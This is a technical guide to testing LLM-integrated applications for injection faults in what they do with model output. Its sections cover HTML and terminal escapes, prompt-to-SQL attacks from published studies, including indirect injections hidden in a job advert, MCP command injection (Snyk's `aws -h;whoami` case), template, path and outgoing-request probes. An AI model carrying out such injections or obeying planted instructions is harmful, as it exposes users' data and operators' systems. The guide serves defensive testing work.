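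The shop might also use the model's conversation title as an email subject line. In a mail header, a line break ends one field and starts the next. The tester can send a title that contains `zq41`, a line break and `X-Zq41: 1`, a field that no mail program uses, then open the source of the received message. If `X-Zq41` appears as a separate field, the application let the title create it.

Exported logs that staff open in a terminal need a different probe, the escape sequences that control the terminal's colours and cursor. These start with the escape byte, `1b` in hexadecimal. MITRE's *CWE-150*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, says they can also clear the screen, create false prompts and, in some terminals, run code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* demonstrated harmless effects with a small program. When the program used GPT-4o to summarise a file containing hidden instructions,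 the terminal beeped and displayed coloured, flashing text.

For a component test, the tester writes `\x1b[32mzq41\x1b[0m` to the log. Here, `\x1b` stands for the escape byte. If the terminal interprets the sequence, `zq41` appears in green. Colour settings vary, so the tester should also check the bytes the application sent to the terminal.

*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends replacing every escape byte (`1b`) with a placeholder, which would let the tester see the rest of the sequence as ordinary characters. In advice on LLM output added in April 2026, MITRE goes further and suggests allowing only printable characters and chosen whitespace. This also removes the bell character, which makes a terminal beep without an escape byte. MITRE also suggests removing escape codes from the model's token vocabulary, but rates this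 as having limited effect because the model could assemble a code from several tokens.

### When a browser blocks the script

A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit what the browser may load or run. If the shop's policy allows scripts only from its own files, the browser will block the `onerror` script in the image probe. The image element will still be in the parsed page, and the console will record the blocked script. The tester then knows that the browser read part of the reply as code, even though the marker never appeared.

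The missing encoding still needs to be fixed. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) says that a policy reduces the harm of an injection but does not replace validation and encoding. Injected HTML can do harm without a script, for example by adding a fake login form. The shop may also show the same reply on a staff page with a weaker policy. Policies also change, and a later version could include `'unsafe-inline'`, which allows injected scripts to run along with the site's own, as De Ryck notes in *Demystifying CSP for modern applications*.

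A policy can also allow more than its authors intended. Willison describes an email assistant, Superhuman AI, whose policy permitted images from a Google address. Google Forms used the same address and stored any data in the requests it received, so an attacker could collect a user's emails through an image link.

The tester should therefore run each probe without the live site's policy, to see whether the display code is faulty, and again with it, to see what an attacker could currently do. Some sites also use Trusted Types, a browser feature that makes `innerHTML` and similar functions reject plain strings. On these sites, a probe in a supporting browser may produce an error and display no text. The error shows engineers which call is unsafe.

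### Sandboxed frames

An application can also display model output in a sandboxed frame, which is an embedded page with fewer permissions. Under WHATWG's standard, the browser by default blocks scripts in such a frame and treats its content as coming from a separate origin, so the content cannot read the shop's cookies or page. If the application allows scripts in the frame, the tester can use a script that tries to set a marker both there and on the surrounding page. Only the marker in the frame should appear.

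Three mistakes can remove this protection. If the frame's content comes from the shop's own origin and the application grants it both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, a script inside can remove the sandbox and reload the page without it. If the content has its own address on the shop's site, a customer who opens that address directly gets no sandbox, so the tester should also open it directly. Finally, if the application writes the content into the frame's `srcdoc` attribute without encoding quotation marks, the attribute probe `zq41" data-zq41="1` ends the value and adds an attribute to the frame itself, outside the sandbox.

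### Answers that arrive in pieces

Chat applications often display an answer while the model is still writing it. The text arrives in pieces, and a tag can begin in one piece and end in the next, so checking each piece alone can miss code split between them. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) advises developers to sanitise all the text received so far. It also recommends that the application stop displaying the answer as soon as the sanitiser removes anything.

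Its sample code, however, applies DOMPurify to the Markdown before converting it to HTML. A Markdown link with a `javascript:` address would pass that check, and the link's safety would then depend on the Markdown parser.

A component test can cover every way of splitting a probe in two. The probe `<b data-zq41="1">zq41</b>` has 25 characters, so it can be split in 24 places. The tester sends it whole and then with each split, and the result should be the same every time. The test also has to monitor the page throughout, because if the application briefly displays an image and then removes it, the final page looks clean even though the browser has already sent the request. An application avoids the problem if it appends each piece as plain text with the browser's `append()` method, which doesn't parse it as HTML.

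### Ten model outputs on two display paths

Eric (2026) reported a small test of display code in *輸出端防禦*, published on the Taiwanese developer site iThome in September 2026. He asked a Gemma 4 model running on his own computer to summarize an event in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Five requests were ordinary, and the other five told the model to include a made-up secret and write active HTML.

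The application then processed each of the ten outputs in two ways. On the unescaped path, it inserted the title and summary directly into a page. On the defended path, it checked the structure of the data, scanned the content for secrets and web addresses, and encoded each field as HTML text. A parser, rather than a browser, checked the resulting pages.

| Outputs | Valid structure | Active HTML, unescaped path | Accepted by the defended path | Active HTML, defended path |
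|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Probe | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The five ordinary summaries are an important control because a defence that rejected everything would also produce no active HTML. All five passed through the defended path with their text intact.

The four probe outputs with a valid structure all became active HTML on the unescaped path. They passed the structure check because each had the right fields and a summary string of acceptable length. A JSON string can contain any HTML tag, so developers who require structured output from a model still have to encode each string for the place where they use it. The fifth probe output had an invalid structure only because JavaScript in it broke the JSON syntax, although Eric had asked the model's software to enforce the structure.

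The zero in the last column doesn't show that the encoder works, because none of the five probe outputs reached it. The content review stopped the four valid outputs, and the structure check stopped the fifth. Eric tested the encoder separately with fixed cases. Two of these, a script tag and an event attribute, contained no secret or web address. Both passed the content review, and the encoder turned them into plain text.

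The test covered one model, one batch and one position, the text of a page. If the batch is treated as a random sample, four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. No script ran and no request left the computer, so the test demonstrated only the second of the four observations, a parser finding new elements. An engineer could check whether the encoder would have stopped the model's own probe outputs by sending the four valid ones through the defended path again with the content review switched off.

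## Testing database queries

The right test for a database query depends on who writes it. In the shop's order lookup, a programmer wrote the SQL and the model supplies only a surname, so the tester needs to check whether a surname can change the query's structure. If the shop also lets customers ask open-ended questions about their orders, such as how much they spent on shoes last year, the model writes the whole statement, because no programmer can prepare a query for every question. The tester then needs to check whether that statement can reach data the customer isn't allowed to see.

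### A surname with an apostrophe

For the order lookup, the tester adds a test customer called O'Neill, with one order, to a copy of the database and passes the surname straight to the lookup function. If the function pastes the surname into the query, the lookup fails. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, writes these lines to its log:

`ERROR:  syntax error at or near "Neill" at character 46`

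`STATEMENT:  SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Neill'`

If the function uses a parameterised query, which binds the surname to a placeholder, the lookup returns the order. With statement logging switched on, the log contains:

`LOG:  execute <unnamed>: SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = $1`

`DETAIL:  Parameters: $1 = 'O''Neill'`

Here `$1` is the placeholder. The surname still has only one apostrophe, because PostgreSQL doubles apostrophes when it prints a value in the log.

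Some database drivers, including psycopg2 for Python, insert the value into the statement before sending it to the database. The log then contains `surname = 'O''Neill'` and no placeholder, even when the application's code uses parameters correctly. The tester should read that code before reporting a fault.

The syntax error shows that an apostrophe can break the query, but not that a value can turn it into a different query that works. To check this, the tester adds a customer with the surname `zq41` and looks up this value:

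`zq'||'41`

In PostgreSQL, `||` joins two strings. If the function pastes the value into the query, the condition becomes `surname = 'zq'||'41'`, and the lookup returns the order that belongs to `zq41`. If the function binds the value, the database searches for the literal surname `zq'||'41` and finds no match. As a control, the tester looks up `zq-41`, which should have no match in either case.

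This probe is harmless only in databases where `||` joins strings. In MySQL's default settings `||` means "or", so the same value would make a faulty lookup return every order. MySQL joins adjacent strings without an operator, so the tester would use `zq' '41` there.

Bound parameters can carry values but not table or column names, so if the model chooses how to sort the orders, the application has to check its choice against a fixed list. Binding also does not stop `%` from acting as a wildcard, so if the lookup uses SQL's `LIKE`, a bound surname of `zq4%` will still find `zq41`. Finally, binding an order number does not check that the order belongs to the customer who asked for it.

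### When the model writes the query

Bound parameters cannot help when the model writes the whole query, as in OWASP's example of a query that deletes every table. If the model writes `SELECT delivery_note FROM orders`, the query is valid SQL, and whether it is a fault depends on whose delivery notes it returns.

The tester can check this with two test customers, numbered 901 and 902, and a planted value in the delivery note of 902's order:

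1. Make a copy of the database with invented customers and the same accounts, permissions and access rules as the live one. PostgreSQL's standard backup of a single database leaves out the accounts, so the tester has to copy them separately.
2. Connect through an account that has the live assistant's read permissions but cannot write.
3. Start a read-only transaction with a time limit of a few seconds for each statement.
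4. Pass a fixed query to the function that normally receives the model's SQL, and save the rows that the database returns.
5. Roll the transaction back, which cancels any changes made inside it.

The tester repeats steps 3 to 5 for each of these runs:

| Logged-in customer | Rows the query requests | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | 901's order | 901's note |
| 902 | 902's order | the planted value |
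| 901 | 902's order | no rows, or a refusal |
| 901 | all orders | only 901's note, or a refusal |

The first two runs are controls. Without the second run, an empty result in the third might only mean that the tester planted the value in the wrong place.

A query made through the application's function is subject to any checks in the application's code, while one sent directly to the database is subject only to the database's own permissions. If the planted value is returned only by the direct query, then only the application's code is protecting it.

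A rollback does not undo everything. In MySQL, deleting a table commits the transaction immediately, so the deletion cannot be rolled back. A rollback also cannot undo an email sent or a file written by a database function. The tester therefore also needs the copy and the restricted account. When Fei and Yang (2026) ran thousands of model-written queries for *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, they similarly used either a transaction that they rolled back or a temporary database.

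### Errors, delays and row counts

An error message in the chat is weak evidence of injection. Models sometimes write invalid SQL without any attack, and a "permission denied" error may mean that a defence worked. Testers can distinguish these cases by checking the database's log.

Testers of ordinary websites often make the database pause for a few seconds and time the response. This works less well on LLM applications because their response times vary too much. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reports average response times of 1.61 to 5.19 seconds for a bookstore chatbot, depending on the question, so a three-second pause could be mistaken for normal variation.

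The number of rows is also ambiguous, because many applications cap it. The tool that *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes returns at most 50 rows by default, so a query that reaches every customer's orders and one that reaches a single customer's 60 orders would both return 50. On a live system, the count also changes whenever someone places an order. A planted value avoids this ambiguity because it identifies the row.

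Delay probes can also do damage on a shared system because each paused query occupies a database connection. If the shop's application has ten connections, ten paused queries leave none for customers. An assistant that retries slow calls could start several paused queries from one message.

A write probe on a shared system can change a real order or set off a confirmation email. Even if the tester rolls it back, the open transaction may lock rows that other customers' requests need. To find out whether the assistant's account could delete orders, the tester can ask PostgreSQL without deleting anything:

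`SELECT has_table_privilege('shop_chat', 'orders', 'DELETE')`

The answer is true or false. If the tester instead attempts a deletion in a read-only transaction, the transaction will block it whatever the account's permissions are.

### Attacks on LangChain and LlamaIndex

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues carried out the first study of attacks that make a model write harmful SQL, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. They posted it in 2023 and published an extended version at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025. They tested LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits that pass a user's question to a model, run the SQL it writes and return the result to the model so it can answer the question.

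The researchers built a job marketplace with a chatbot and a PostgreSQL database. Because the chatbot's account had unrestricted access, the model was the only safeguard. They tried seven attacks:

- Three used LangChain's original prompt, which did not forbid anything. The user simply asked the chatbot to delete a table, change a record or show everyone's details.
- Two were direct injections against a prompt with added rules. One got around a ban on changing data, and the other a ban on reading other users' data.
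- Two were indirect injections hidden in a job advertisement. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, and the other made it change a user's email address while answering an ordinary question.

With GPT-3.5, six of the seven attacks succeeded in all 20 runs in every setup the researchers tried them in. The seventh, the false answer about jobs, succeeded every time when the chatbot could run one query per question, but in only 60% of runs when it could run several. The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose nearly the same words each time, so 20 runs of one prompt are much weaker evidence than 20 different prompts would be.

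They then repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. The last two were too unreliable for some of the tests. The other models were vulnerable to all four attacks, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but did not hide the change. The email attack failed on GPT-4 in the 2023 version but worked by 2025, so the researchers may just not have found the right wording earlier.

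Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not get similar techniques to work on the newer models they tested in 2026, so these success rates are out of date. The earlier study's findings about application code are less dated. Two security analysts attacked local copies of five open-source applications and succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. Some attacks did not apply because of the application's design. Dataherald's code, for example, blocked all database writes, which ruled out both attacks that changed data, whichever model it used.

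### How the defences compare

The two versions of the study tested five defences against the seven attacks. Only the 2023 version tested a read-only database account, and only the 2025 version tested a check on the query.

| Defence | Four attacks that changed data | Two that read other users' data | One that gave a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | stopped all four | stopped neither | did not stop it |
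| Check that allows only `SELECT` | stopped all four | stopped neither | did not stop it |
| Query rewriting | stopped none | stopped both | did not stop it |
| User's own data placed in the prompt | stopped none | stopped both | did not stop it |
| Second model that inspects query results | stopped one | stopped neither | stopped it |

Of the defences in the table, only the second model stopped the false answer, because that attack needs only a permitted read. The final version of this guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five, with no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Many of the malicious texts were a model's variations on the same analysts' attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the guard would detect a new kind of attack. The researchers report about 0.43 seconds per check, but their total of 64.15 seconds for 60 texts works out at 1.07 seconds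 each, which is still tolerable in a chat.

A restricted account is the strongest defence against writes because it does not depend on recognising a dangerous query. In a bulletin about its PostgreSQL server for AI agents, AWS (2026) recommends a dedicated account with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

PostgreSQL permissions can cover individual columns, although the 2023 version of the study objects that permissions apply only to whole tables. PostgreSQL also has row-level security, a set of rules for which rows of a table an account can use. A suitable rule can withhold 902's order from any query made for 901. AWS warns that administrator accounts bypass these rules, and by default so does the account that owns the table. A tester who uses a different account from the live assistant's may therefore see a protection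 that customers do not have.

The database also needs to identify the customer making the request, so many applications store the customer number in a session setting that the rule checks. If the model's SQL can change that setting, it can also change whose orders the database returns. The tester can check this on the copy by trying to change the setting from 901 to 902 before requesting the planted row.

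An application can check a query against an allowed list by parsing it and accepting only permitted statements, tables and functions. The version that Pedro and colleagues tested added 0.7 milliseconds per query. Simpler checks are easy to get wrong. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a "read-only" mode that checked only whether the text began with `SELECT`, although the driver accepted several statements in one string. Datadog Security Labs found the same problem in a server that relied on a read-only transaction. A list of forbidden terms can also fail if it misses one. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787*, an incomplete list in the AWS server might have let an attacker modify data.

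A harmless probe for multiple statements is `SELECT 1; SELECT 2`, which an application that allows one statement at a time should reject. As a control, `SELECT 'update'` should pass because it only returns a word. On a private copy of the database, the tester can also try a statement that begins with `WITH` and changes a planted row, because PostgreSQL allows such statements to modify data.

*GRID* (2026) describes a system that applies the list while the model is writing the query. It limits the model's choice of next token, so a user with read-only rights cannot get a `DELETE` statement. Its rules cover verbs, clauses, tables and columns. They would not protect 902's order, because 901 may legitimately read the table that contains it.

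**Query rewriting.** Rewriting adds the missing limit on rows. If the model writes `SELECT delivery_note FROM orders` for customer 901, the application runs this instead:

`SELECT delivery_note FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 901) AS my_orders`

The customer number has to come from the login session, because a user can influence anything the model writes. In the study, rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. Rewriting protects only the tables on the developer's list, so the tester should try to reach the planted row by every route the database offers, which may include joins, nested queries, and views (stored queries that other queries can use like tables). If a view called `order_summary` reads from `orders` and is missing from the list, a query on it returns 902's order unchanged.

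Telling the model which data a user may see is the weakest of these defences, and it can fail without an attacker. Fei and Yang gave models an access policy and asked them ordinary questions from three public datasets. GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of cases.

Not every violation would have leaked data, because the researchers also counted cases in which the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. On the second dataset, GPT-5-mini broke the policy in 12.7% of cases, but its query used a forbidden column in only about 4.5%. When the researchers removed the forbidden columns from the prompt, that share rose to about 9.4%, because the model guessed their names. *DRL* (2026), which describes a layer of software between a model and a database, also points out that showing the model only five tables does not restrict its query to those five.

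A stronger model may follow such instructions more often. In *Words Become SQL*, a later article on their study, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 was generally harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5 but advise against relying on this difference.

If an application combines several defences, the tester can switch them off one at a time on the copy and repeat the request for 902's order. If the request fails with every defence on but returns the planted value once the tester removes the instructions, the shop has no working limit on which rows its assistant can read. The fix belongs in the database's access rules or the code that rewrites queries.

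## Testing shell commands, templates, file paths and outgoing requests

A shell reads a line of text, replaces variables with their values, splits the line at spaces outside quotation marks and removes the quotation marks. It then starts the program named in the first word and gives it the other words as separate arguments. For `export-log --title "Late parcel"`, the shop's export program receives two arguments, `--title` and `Late parcel`, but it would receive three without the quotation marks.

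An application can start the export program in two ways. In Python, the unsafe way passes one string to a shell:

`subprocess.run("export-log --title " + title, shell=True)`

The safe way passes a list and uses no shell:

`subprocess.run(["export-log", "--title", title])`

In the second version the title is a single item in the list, so even `Returns & refunds` reaches the program whole.

### A stub that records its arguments

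To find out which way the application works, the tester can replace the export program with a stub, a stand-in that only records the arguments it receives. On Linux or macOS, two lines are enough:

`#!/bin/sh`

`printf '[%s]\n' "$@" >> /tmp/zq41-args.txt`

This stub writes each argument in brackets on its own line. The tester names the file `export-log`, makes it executable and puts its folder first in `PATH`, the list of folders the system searches for programs. An application that calls the real program by its full path will bypass the stub, so the tester first sends an ordinary title and checks that the stub recorded it.

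The tester then passes four titles to the export function. None adds a command, and the last uses the planted variable from the earlier log-export probe.

| How the application passes the title | `zq41 zq42` | `zq41"zq"42` | `zq41'zq'42` | `zq41-$PROBE_ZQ41` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell string, no quotation marks | two arguments | `zq41zq42` | `zq41zq42` | shows the planted value |
| Shell string, in double quotation marks | unchanged | `zq41zq42` | unchanged | shows the planted value |
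| The same, with double quotation marks in the title escaped | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | shows the planted value |
| Shell string, in single quotation marks | unchanged | unchanged | `zq41zq42` | unchanged |
| Item in a list | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

If a title arrives as one unchanged argument, either the shell treated it as data or no shell was involved. A split or altered title suggests that a shell interpreted it, unless the application itself trims or rewrites titles. An application that correctly quotes every title for the shell is also safe, and gives the same results as the last row.

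The surname `O'Neill` is a poor first probe here. Without quotation marks around the name, the shell treats the apostrophe as an opening quote with no closing one, reports a syntax error and doesn't run the command. The stub's file then stays empty, which a tester could mistake for a pass.

### Values that a program reads as options

A list keeps the title in one piece, but the export program may still read it as an option, because most command-line programs treat any argument that begins with a hyphen that way. If the shop passes the title without `--title` before it and the model writes the title `--version`, the program may print its version number and export nothing. Security engineers call this option injection or argument injection (CWE-88).

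The stub can't detect this fault because it records `--version` as one intact argument. The tester needs to run the real program on a test copy, with a title such as `--zq41`. An error about an unknown option shows that the program read the title as an option. As a control, the title `zq41` should export normally.

The severity of this fault depends on the program's options. Some options write to a chosen file or start another program, and the tester can list these from the manual without using them. Many programs treat everything after a bare `--` as plain values, so placing `--` before the title often fixes the fault. If the program doesn't support `--`, the application can reject titles that begin with a hyphen.

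### The Model Context Protocol

Many models now reach programs, files and websites through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), an article by the security company Snyk, describes the protocol's parts. The host is the AI application, such as the code editor Cursor. It connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools (functions the model can call). A server may run on the user's computer or elsewhere.

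When a session starts, the host asks each server for a list of its tools, with each tool's description and parameters. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The host sends them to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard fixes the format of a call but enforces no limits on what the call may do. If a parameter accepts text, the server has to decide whether that text is safe.

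Snyk's article includes a small server that lists a folder by running `os.system(f"ls {path}")`, which passes the model's text to a shell. Python's `os.system` returns only a status number, usually 0 for success, not the command's output, so the tool would reply `Dir contents: 0` whether or not a second command ran. A tester who looked for a marker in that reply would miss the fault, but replacing `ls` with a stub that records its arguments would show that the shell had split the path in two.

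### CVE-2025-5277 in aws-mcp-server

The open-source aws-mcp-server, which is separate from Amazon's own MCP server, lets an assistant manage an Amazon cloud account through `aws`, Amazon's command-line program. In April 2025 Snyk reported a command injection vulnerability in aws-mcp-server, which became CVE-2025-5277. The CVE record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), classifies the vulnerability as CWE-78 and lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected.

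The model supplied the whole command as one string. According to Snyk, the server checked only that the string began with `aws` and that it did not directly call critical services. The server then passed the string to a shell. The project had knowingly accepted this risk. An early description in Glama's directory of MCP servers, *AWS Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, acknowledges the use of `shell=True` and the danger of command injection. The project relied on a trusted user, a container and restricted cloud permissions to limit the damage.

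Snyk's proof of concept was the string `aws -h;whoami`, which passed the check because it began with `aws`. The shell treated the semicolon as the end of the first command and then ran `whoami`. The server returned the status `success` and the account name, `raul-snyk`.

Snyk called the server directly with MCP Inspector, a debugging tool, so no model could have generated the account name. The command changed nothing and revealed no password or key. A control run with `aws -h` alone would show that the account name does not appear in an ordinary reply.

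Snyk also showed that instructions hidden in a project file could make Cursor add the same ending to a developer's ordinary request. This demonstrated how an attacker could reach the fault that the direct call had already revealed.

On 10 April Snyk found vulnerable code remaining after a first fix, and the maintainer then corrected it. The project's notes for version 1.3.0, in GitHub's *Releases*, describe a switch from `create_subprocess_shell`, which passes a string to a shell, to `create_subprocess_exec`, which starts a program directly from a list. Version 1.3.0 also added rules that block dangerous commands.

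In the 1.3.0 code, which Glama also hosts, the server splits the model's string into words itself. It follows the shell's rules for quotation marks but gives the semicolon no special meaning. A stub named `aws` would show the difference:

| Command from the model | Arguments before 1.3.0 | Arguments in 1.3.0, if the new rules accept the command |
|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls` | `s3` and `ls` | `s3` and `ls` |
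| `aws -h;whoami` | `-h`, and the shell also runs `whoami` | `-h;whoami` |

The model supplies a whole command here, so splitting it is normal, and the tester checks whether the semicolon stays inside an argument. An engineer looking for the fault in Snyk's article may be confused because the code there already uses `create_subprocess_exec`.

The project's own tests instead replace Python's program launcher with a mock, an object that records how other code calls it. In the 1.3.0 test file on Glama, one test sends `aws s3 ls` and requires the launcher to receive exactly `aws`, `s3` and `ls`. No test in the file includes a semicolon, so the tests don't check for this fault. A mock also records the arguments before any shell could change them, whereas a stub program records them afterwards and so gives better evidence of what a shell did.

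Retesting with `whoami` needs care. The allowed list in version 1.3.0 of alexei-led's *AWS Model Context Protocol Server* includes both `whoami` and `curl`, a program that makes web requests. These commands may follow a pipe, the `|` character that sends one program's output to the next. The command `aws s3 ls | whoami` could therefore print the account name even if the repair had worked.

### When running commands is the tool's purpose

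Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to run arbitrary commands from their count of vulnerabilities, because running commands is the purpose of these tools. Escaping the model's text would break them. A finding about such a tool concerns permissions: who can trigger a command, which account it runs under, and whether anyone approves it first. The fix may be a restricted account, an isolated container or an approval step. Approval is a weak safeguard if people don't read the whole command. In Snyk's demonstration, Cursor asked the developer for approval, but the command began with the expected request to list storage.

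The aws-mcp-server project is harder to classify because the server was meant to run some commands. In April 2025 these were commands that began with `aws`, and version 1.3.0 also permitted 50 Unix commands after a pipe, including `rm` and `ssh`. Snyk's `whoami` was still an injection fault because it followed a semicolon instead of a pipe, which the design did not provide for. The project later removed its command filters. In *Security Architecture*, the maintainer, alexei-led, argues that piped commands bypassed the filters anyway, that attackers can get around pattern matching, and that permissions belong in Identity and Access Management (IAM), Amazon's permission system. The description of version 1.7.0 in PyPI's *AWS MCP Server* includes the statement "Your IAM policy is your security boundary."

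Other researchers disagreed. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how the server handled its list of allowed commands. Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw in September 2025, and the maintainer rejected the report in December. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.7.0 as affected, with no fix available. The advisory doesn't give the input or the line of code, so an engineer cannot tell whether the flaw remained after the filters were removed.

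The maintainer's argument is convincing for the cloud account. If the account has no right to create users, a command to create one will fail however the model words it. But an IAM policy does not control which files a command can read on the developer's computer. That depends on a container or the server's sandbox, and the later code uses a sandbox only when one is available.

The maintainer also assumes that the assistant's user is the trusted person who set it up. That was true in Snyk's demonstration, but the hostile text came from a file. A tester should therefore check the two boundaries separately, by planting one object in the cloud account and one file on the computer.

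### Templates

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a template engine for Python, as the template itself:

`from_string(response).render()`

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack in which the server ran any expression between double braces in the model's reply, which let the attacker run `whoami`. A tester can prove the same fault without running a command.

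The tester gives the engine a variable called `probe_zq41`, which holds a random value, and sends this text in place of the model's reply:

`[zq41 {{ probe_zq41 }}]`

If the random value appears between the brackets, the engine evaluated the text. If the braces appear unchanged, the engine treated them as data. If nothing appears between the brackets, the result is ambiguous. Jinja2 by default prints nothing for a variable it can't find, so the engine may have evaluated the text without access to the planted variable. This is likely in the application above, because `render()` passes no variables. The tester can add the variable to the engine's global values instead. A filter that deletes double braces would produce the same result, so the tester should also check the string that reached the engine.

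Testers can also use a planted variable to confirm that the server evaluated the template, because only the server's engine can read it. If they use a calculation such as `{{7*7}}` instead, they can't tell whether the server or the browser produced the 49, since some browser frameworks also evaluate double braces.

For the repair, a programmer writes a fixed template and passes the reply as a value:

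`from_string("{{ reply }}").render(reply=response)`

Jinja2 inserts the value without evaluating it, so the same probe should now appear with its braces. The reply still needs HTML encoding if it goes into a web page.

### File paths

Suppose the shop's assistant can open help articles in the folder `/srv/shop/help`, and the model supplies the file name. The tester places files containing random values outside that folder and passes their paths directly to the function that opens articles.

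| Path | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|
| `../probe/zq41.txt` | the application allows `..`, which means the parent folder |
| `/srv/shop/probe/zq41.txt` | a full path replaces the permitted folder |
| `../help-private/zq41.txt` | the application checks only that the path begins with `/srv/shop/help` |
| `zq41-link` | the application follows a link inside the folder to a file outside it |

The last probe matters only if an attacker could place such a link in the folder, for instance by uploading an archive. If a planted value comes back, the function read a file it should have refused. The application should follow any links to find the file's real location, then check that this location is inside the permitted folder.

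A failed read proves little unless the application's account can read the planted file. The tester can check this by logging in as that account and opening the file. Requesting an ordinary help article is a useful second control.

Snyk found a simple version of this fault in markdownify-mcp, a server that converts files and web pages to Markdown. One function checked only that the requested file existed. Snyk's demonstration requested `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Linux computer. A planted file would be better evidence because a model can produce typical `/etc/passwd` contents without reading the file.

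Testers should try each of a product's access settings. Amazon's server restricts file operations to a working folder by default, but users can also block local paths entirely or remove the restriction. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) describes a fault in versions before 1.3.9 that could bypass both restricted settings. The unrestricted setting serves as a control, because the planted file should be readable there but not under the other two.

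### Outgoing requests

If a model can choose which address the application's server contacts, an attacker may be able to use the server to reach systems closed to outsiders. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. For example, if the shop's assistant fetches parcel-tracking pages, it should contact only the courier's website.

The tester passes the fetching function an address on a server the tester owns, such as `https://zq41-07.probe.example/`. A request to that address suggests the function isn't limited to the courier. The evidence is stronger if the server answers with a new random value and the function returns it, since this connects the request to the function. The tester should also try a permitted test address that redirects to the tester's server, because some applications check only the first address.

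If a tool is supposed to open any web page, a callback shows only normal use. The tester can instead set up a harmless internal page containing a planted value on the test network and check whether the tool returns that value. TicketOracle's assistant could reach an internal service of this kind.

Callbacks often have innocent causes, especially when the probe passes through a chat or an email:

| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
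|---|---|---|
| Link scanner | a security filter opens links to look for malware | the request comes from the filter's network, sometimes before the user opens the message |
| Preview | a chat program fetches the page's title and image | a link in an ordinary message has the same effect |
| Cache | a program refreshes its stored copy of an earlier page | the request uses an address from an earlier run |

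A good control is to switch off the fetching function, leave everything else running and send a new address. If a request still arrives, something else made it. The tester should put each run's marker in the server's name, as in the example above, rather than only in the path, because a lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses, contains the name but not the path.

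Caches can also hide a fault. If a cache already holds a copy of the page, it may respond to the application's request, so the tester's server receives nothing. Using a new address for each run prevents this.

A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic is a more common reason that no callback arrives. *MCP-EXEC-01*, an unofficial draft rule in the MCP Security Standard, tells testers to try a command that contacts an outside server and verify that no connection occurs. A vulnerable server would pass this test on a computer with no outside access. The tester can guard against this by first making a plain request to the callback server from the same computer and account as the application. If that request doesn't arrive, the test can't give a meaningful negative result.

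A firewall sometimes blocks the web request but lets the DNS lookup through. The lookup is weaker evidence than a completed request because it shows only that something tried to resolve the name, which may have been a mail filter or a logging tool. Background jobs can make a request hours later, so the tester should leave the callback server running after the test.

If the firewall blocks requests to the internet, the tester can put the callback server inside the test network and repeat the probe, because the firewall may still let the application contact other internal systems, such as the shop's order system.

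## Experiments with the model running

When the model is running, the tester cannot feed fixed text directly to a sink and can only send a request and see what the model produces. The model may refuse, rewrite the text or behave differently on the next run. Such a test can show how often an attacker's text would reach the sink, but a component test more reliably shows whether the sink is faulty.

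### How a probe gets lost in the model

A tester might ask the shop's assistant to title a conversation `zq41-$PROBE_ZQ41`, the log-export probe with the planted variable. The model may refuse because the title looks like an attack, write a tidier title such as "Probe test", or answer in the chat without exporting anything. None of these runs would show the planted value, even if the shell still expands variables.

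When testing MCP servers, Sun and colleagues saw models rewrite payloads in this way. In one case, the model replaced the payload in a project-number field with an ordinary number. In another, it escaped the quotation marks and semicolons in a file path before sending it to the server. Both servers were vulnerable, and the test payloads failed only because the model had changed them.

A model may also never call the right tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks that require several tools in a set order. Its first prompts produced the intended order in only 27% of runs. It then compared the record of each run with the intended order and added whatever the prompt had left out, such as a step that creates a file needed later. The revised prompts produced the intended order in 95% of runs.

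For each run, the tester should record how far the probe got:

| What happened | What it shows about the sink | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | nothing | run a component test |
| The model called another tool, or none | nothing | make the request clearer |
| The model changed the special characters | nothing about the original text | send the original text in a component test |
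| The text arrived intact and had no effect | the sink treated this text as data, or another defence stopped it | check that the oracle can detect a known fault |
| The text arrived intact and the planted value appeared | the sink interpreted the text | compare with a control run |

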